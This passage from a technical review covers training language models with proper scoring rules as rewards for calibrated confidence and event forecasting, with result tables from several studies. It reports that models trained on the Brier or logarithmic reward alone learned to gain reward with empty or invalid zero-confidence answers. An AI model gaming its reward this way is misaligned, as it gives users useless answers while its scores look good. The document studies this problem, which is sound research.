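The relative weight of the two terms matters. If the Brier term counted double, the expected reward would be 2q² − q, which is negative when q is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer would beat an honest attempt on hard questions. For a score with entropy H, the expected reward is q − H(q). For this never to fall as q rises, the slope of H must be at most 1. The Brier score just meets this condition, but the logarithmic score fails it because its entropy is infinitely steep at zero. With the logarithmic score and a reward of 1 for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer does better than an honest one whenever q is below about 65%, and no finite reward for correctness removes the problem entirely. Damani and colleagues prove the general condition, although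 the last line of their derivation drops a term and a sign.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table gives the results on test questions. The ROC area measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

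| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The second row shows what a model would score by reporting 100% confidence every time. If it is wrong on 37% of questions, its calibration error and Brier score are both 0.37, and its ROC area is 0.50. The Brier term removed this collapse with little loss of accuracy. Much of the gain came from getting the average confidence right, since always reporting 62% would have given a Brier score of about 0.24. The ROC area shows that the model also learned something about which of its answers were correct.

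The improvement was less complete in other tests. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.21, well below the 0.46 from the correctness reward but still large. On mathematics, the Brier term cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate confidence model was equally well calibrated and better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

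### Proper rewards that a model can game

Damani and colleagues also tried the Brier reward without the correctness reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score was a perfect 0. The Brier score is strictly proper for a fixed event, but here the model could influence the event by choosing its answer. When they applied the Brier reward only to the part of the text about confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the ROC area was only 0.53.

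The logarithmic version failed in a task designed to expose its weakness. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one, but it could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic reward, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier reward, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic reward did not resort to invalid answers. It reached 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier reward. Damani and colleagues think that whether a model learns to exploit the logarithmic reward in this way depends on its size and on the data.

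Later work uses confidence differently in training. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the reward of correctness minus a Brier penalty, but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another method, DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because the two goals can conflict.

DCPO's confidence reward, as Fan and colleagues write it, has the same flaw as the rain example. It penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes whether this answer was correct with the share of correct answers among several attempts. Suppose the two are weighted equally and the model is right 70% of the time. The target is then 85% after a correct answer and 35% after a wrong one. Stating the median target, 85%, gives the smallest expected penalty. With squared distance, the best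 confidence to state would be the mean target, 70%. Fan and colleagues report that the original analysis found calibrated confidence to be optimal, but for this formula that holds only if the target is the share of correct attempts alone.

Fan and colleagues object to sampling the confidence as text. If a model should say 70% but says 60% half the time and 80% the other half, the variation adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score. A model can avoid this penalty by always giving the same confidence in the same situation. They found that models used only a handful of different numbers, even after training with a Brier term, so correct and wrong answers often had the same confidence. They instead reserve two special tokens, read the confidence from the tokens' relative probability, and train it directly on squared error. In their tests on mathematics and code, this gave the best accuracy and calibration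 of the methods they compared.

### How normalisation undoes a proper score

The training algorithm can also distort a proper reward. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, the model answers each question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division makes forecasts overconfident.

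In the first experiment, a minimal model forecast yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of "yes". The reward was the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. With GRPO, the model ended up forecasting 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category with a chance below 50%, the most extreme forecasts available. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

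Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts are all close to 70%. The higher forecasts in the group get better rewards if the event happens, and the lower ones do if it doesn't. Under a proper score, raising the forecast slightly loses 7/3 as much reward if the event doesn't happen as it gains if it does. That exactly balances the odds of 7 to 3, so the forecasts stay where they are. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the gain and the loss the same size. A forecast one standard deviation above the group's average then gets +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The forecasts therefore rise, and they keep rising because the same calculation applies at 80% or 90%.

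The normalised reward thus pushes the model towards certainty, just as the correctness reward does. The argument applies to any smooth score with positive weight at every threshold, because the slopes for the two outcomes always balance in this way. It supports Bereket and Leskovec's conjecture that strictly proper scores in general have this problem under GRPO. They found the same bias when they calculated the updates for the Brier score.

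The effect also appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-4B, trained to forecast whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect cells. Its calibration error was 0.292 when the training algorithm divided by the standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Two other algorithms without this division had errors of about 0.04. Accuracy was 67–68% in every case, so anyone checking only accuracy would have missed the fault. Damani and colleagues had left out the division in their experiments.

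### Five proper rewards compared

Even with the division removed, different proper scores can produce different forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five proper scores in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions drawn from news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date. They then tested it on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved to "yes".

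Two of the rewards were scores that weight thresholds by a beta density. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on thresholds near 12%, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. The table shows the main results, with the logarithmic score written as a penalty, so lower is better.

| Training reward | Logarithmic score | Brier score | Calibration error | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
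| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The models trained with each of the five rewards all improved on the untrained model. Every score's expected penalty is lowest when the forecast p equals the event's chance q, but the scores correct errors with different strengths. The slope of the expected penalty is w(p)(p − q), where w is the score's weight in Schervish's formula. Beta(8,8) has over a thousand times more weight at 50% than at 10%, so it barely corrects a forecast of 5% for an event with a 10% chance. That probably explains why it improved calibration so little on questions where most answers were "no". A model with limited training never reaches the optimum on every question, and the weights influence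 which errors remain.

The table reports one training run for each reward, so small differences may be due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random seeds each, the Brier-trained model's small lead on the Brier score disappeared. The average Brier scores were 0.1651 for logarithmic training and 0.1662 for Brier training, with identical ROC areas of 0.7395. The logarithmic reward still had the lower calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066. Answer length also varied, from 363 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the rewards were not compared at equal amounts of computation.

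A more durable difference was in the kind of error each reward reduced. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide the improvement in Brier score into less bias, more information about the outcomes and less random noise. Both rewards mainly reduced bias, but Brier training added more information than logarithmic training, which removed more noise. This contrast held up across the repeated runs. A low-noise model matters less to someone who can average several forecasts for each question, because averaging removes much of the noise.

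### Learning from single outcomes

Another difficulty with event forecasting is that each question resolves only once. As in forecasting contests, it can take hundreds of events to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one, so each question gives only a weak signal.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis that appeared online in June 2026, tested how much this noise matters. Levy trained a small model in three ways on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version learned from the true answers. Another treated each answer as a percentage chance and learned from a single random outcome, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise. The third got rewards only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the first version answered correctly about 75% of the time, the second about 65% and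 the third about 67.5%, so learning from random outcomes was no better than being rewarded for format alone.

The same thing happened with real events when Levy trained models on the outcomes of resolved questions from forecasting platforms. The models ended up forecasting 50% for everything. Training on prices from Polymarket, a prediction market, worked much better. It cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average logarithmic penalty, measured against market prices, from 1.66 to 0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored 0.62 on the same questions. Because this penalty measures agreement with the market, a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes.

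In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the experiments used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, which weakens the results on outcomes. But this division normally drives forecasts to the extremes, so it doesn't obviously explain why the models settled on 50%. Turtel and colleagues' results show that single outcomes can be enough with a larger model, thousands of questions and no division.

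Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, found another case where a proper reward made calibration worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the winners of American football games in progress. Rewarding it on the actual outcome failed because the outcome was too noisy and training corrupted the model's written reasoning. They replaced the outcome in the reward with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations. If that share is a good estimate of the true chance of winning, the best forecast stays the same and most of the noise is removed.

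Singh and colleagues also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model forecast without reasoning or by applying the updates only to the forecast. The model that forecast without reasoning was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without special training. Its Brier score was no better than the leading model's or that of a simple table of past results. The market still did slightly better, which they attribute to live information about the game that the models did not have.
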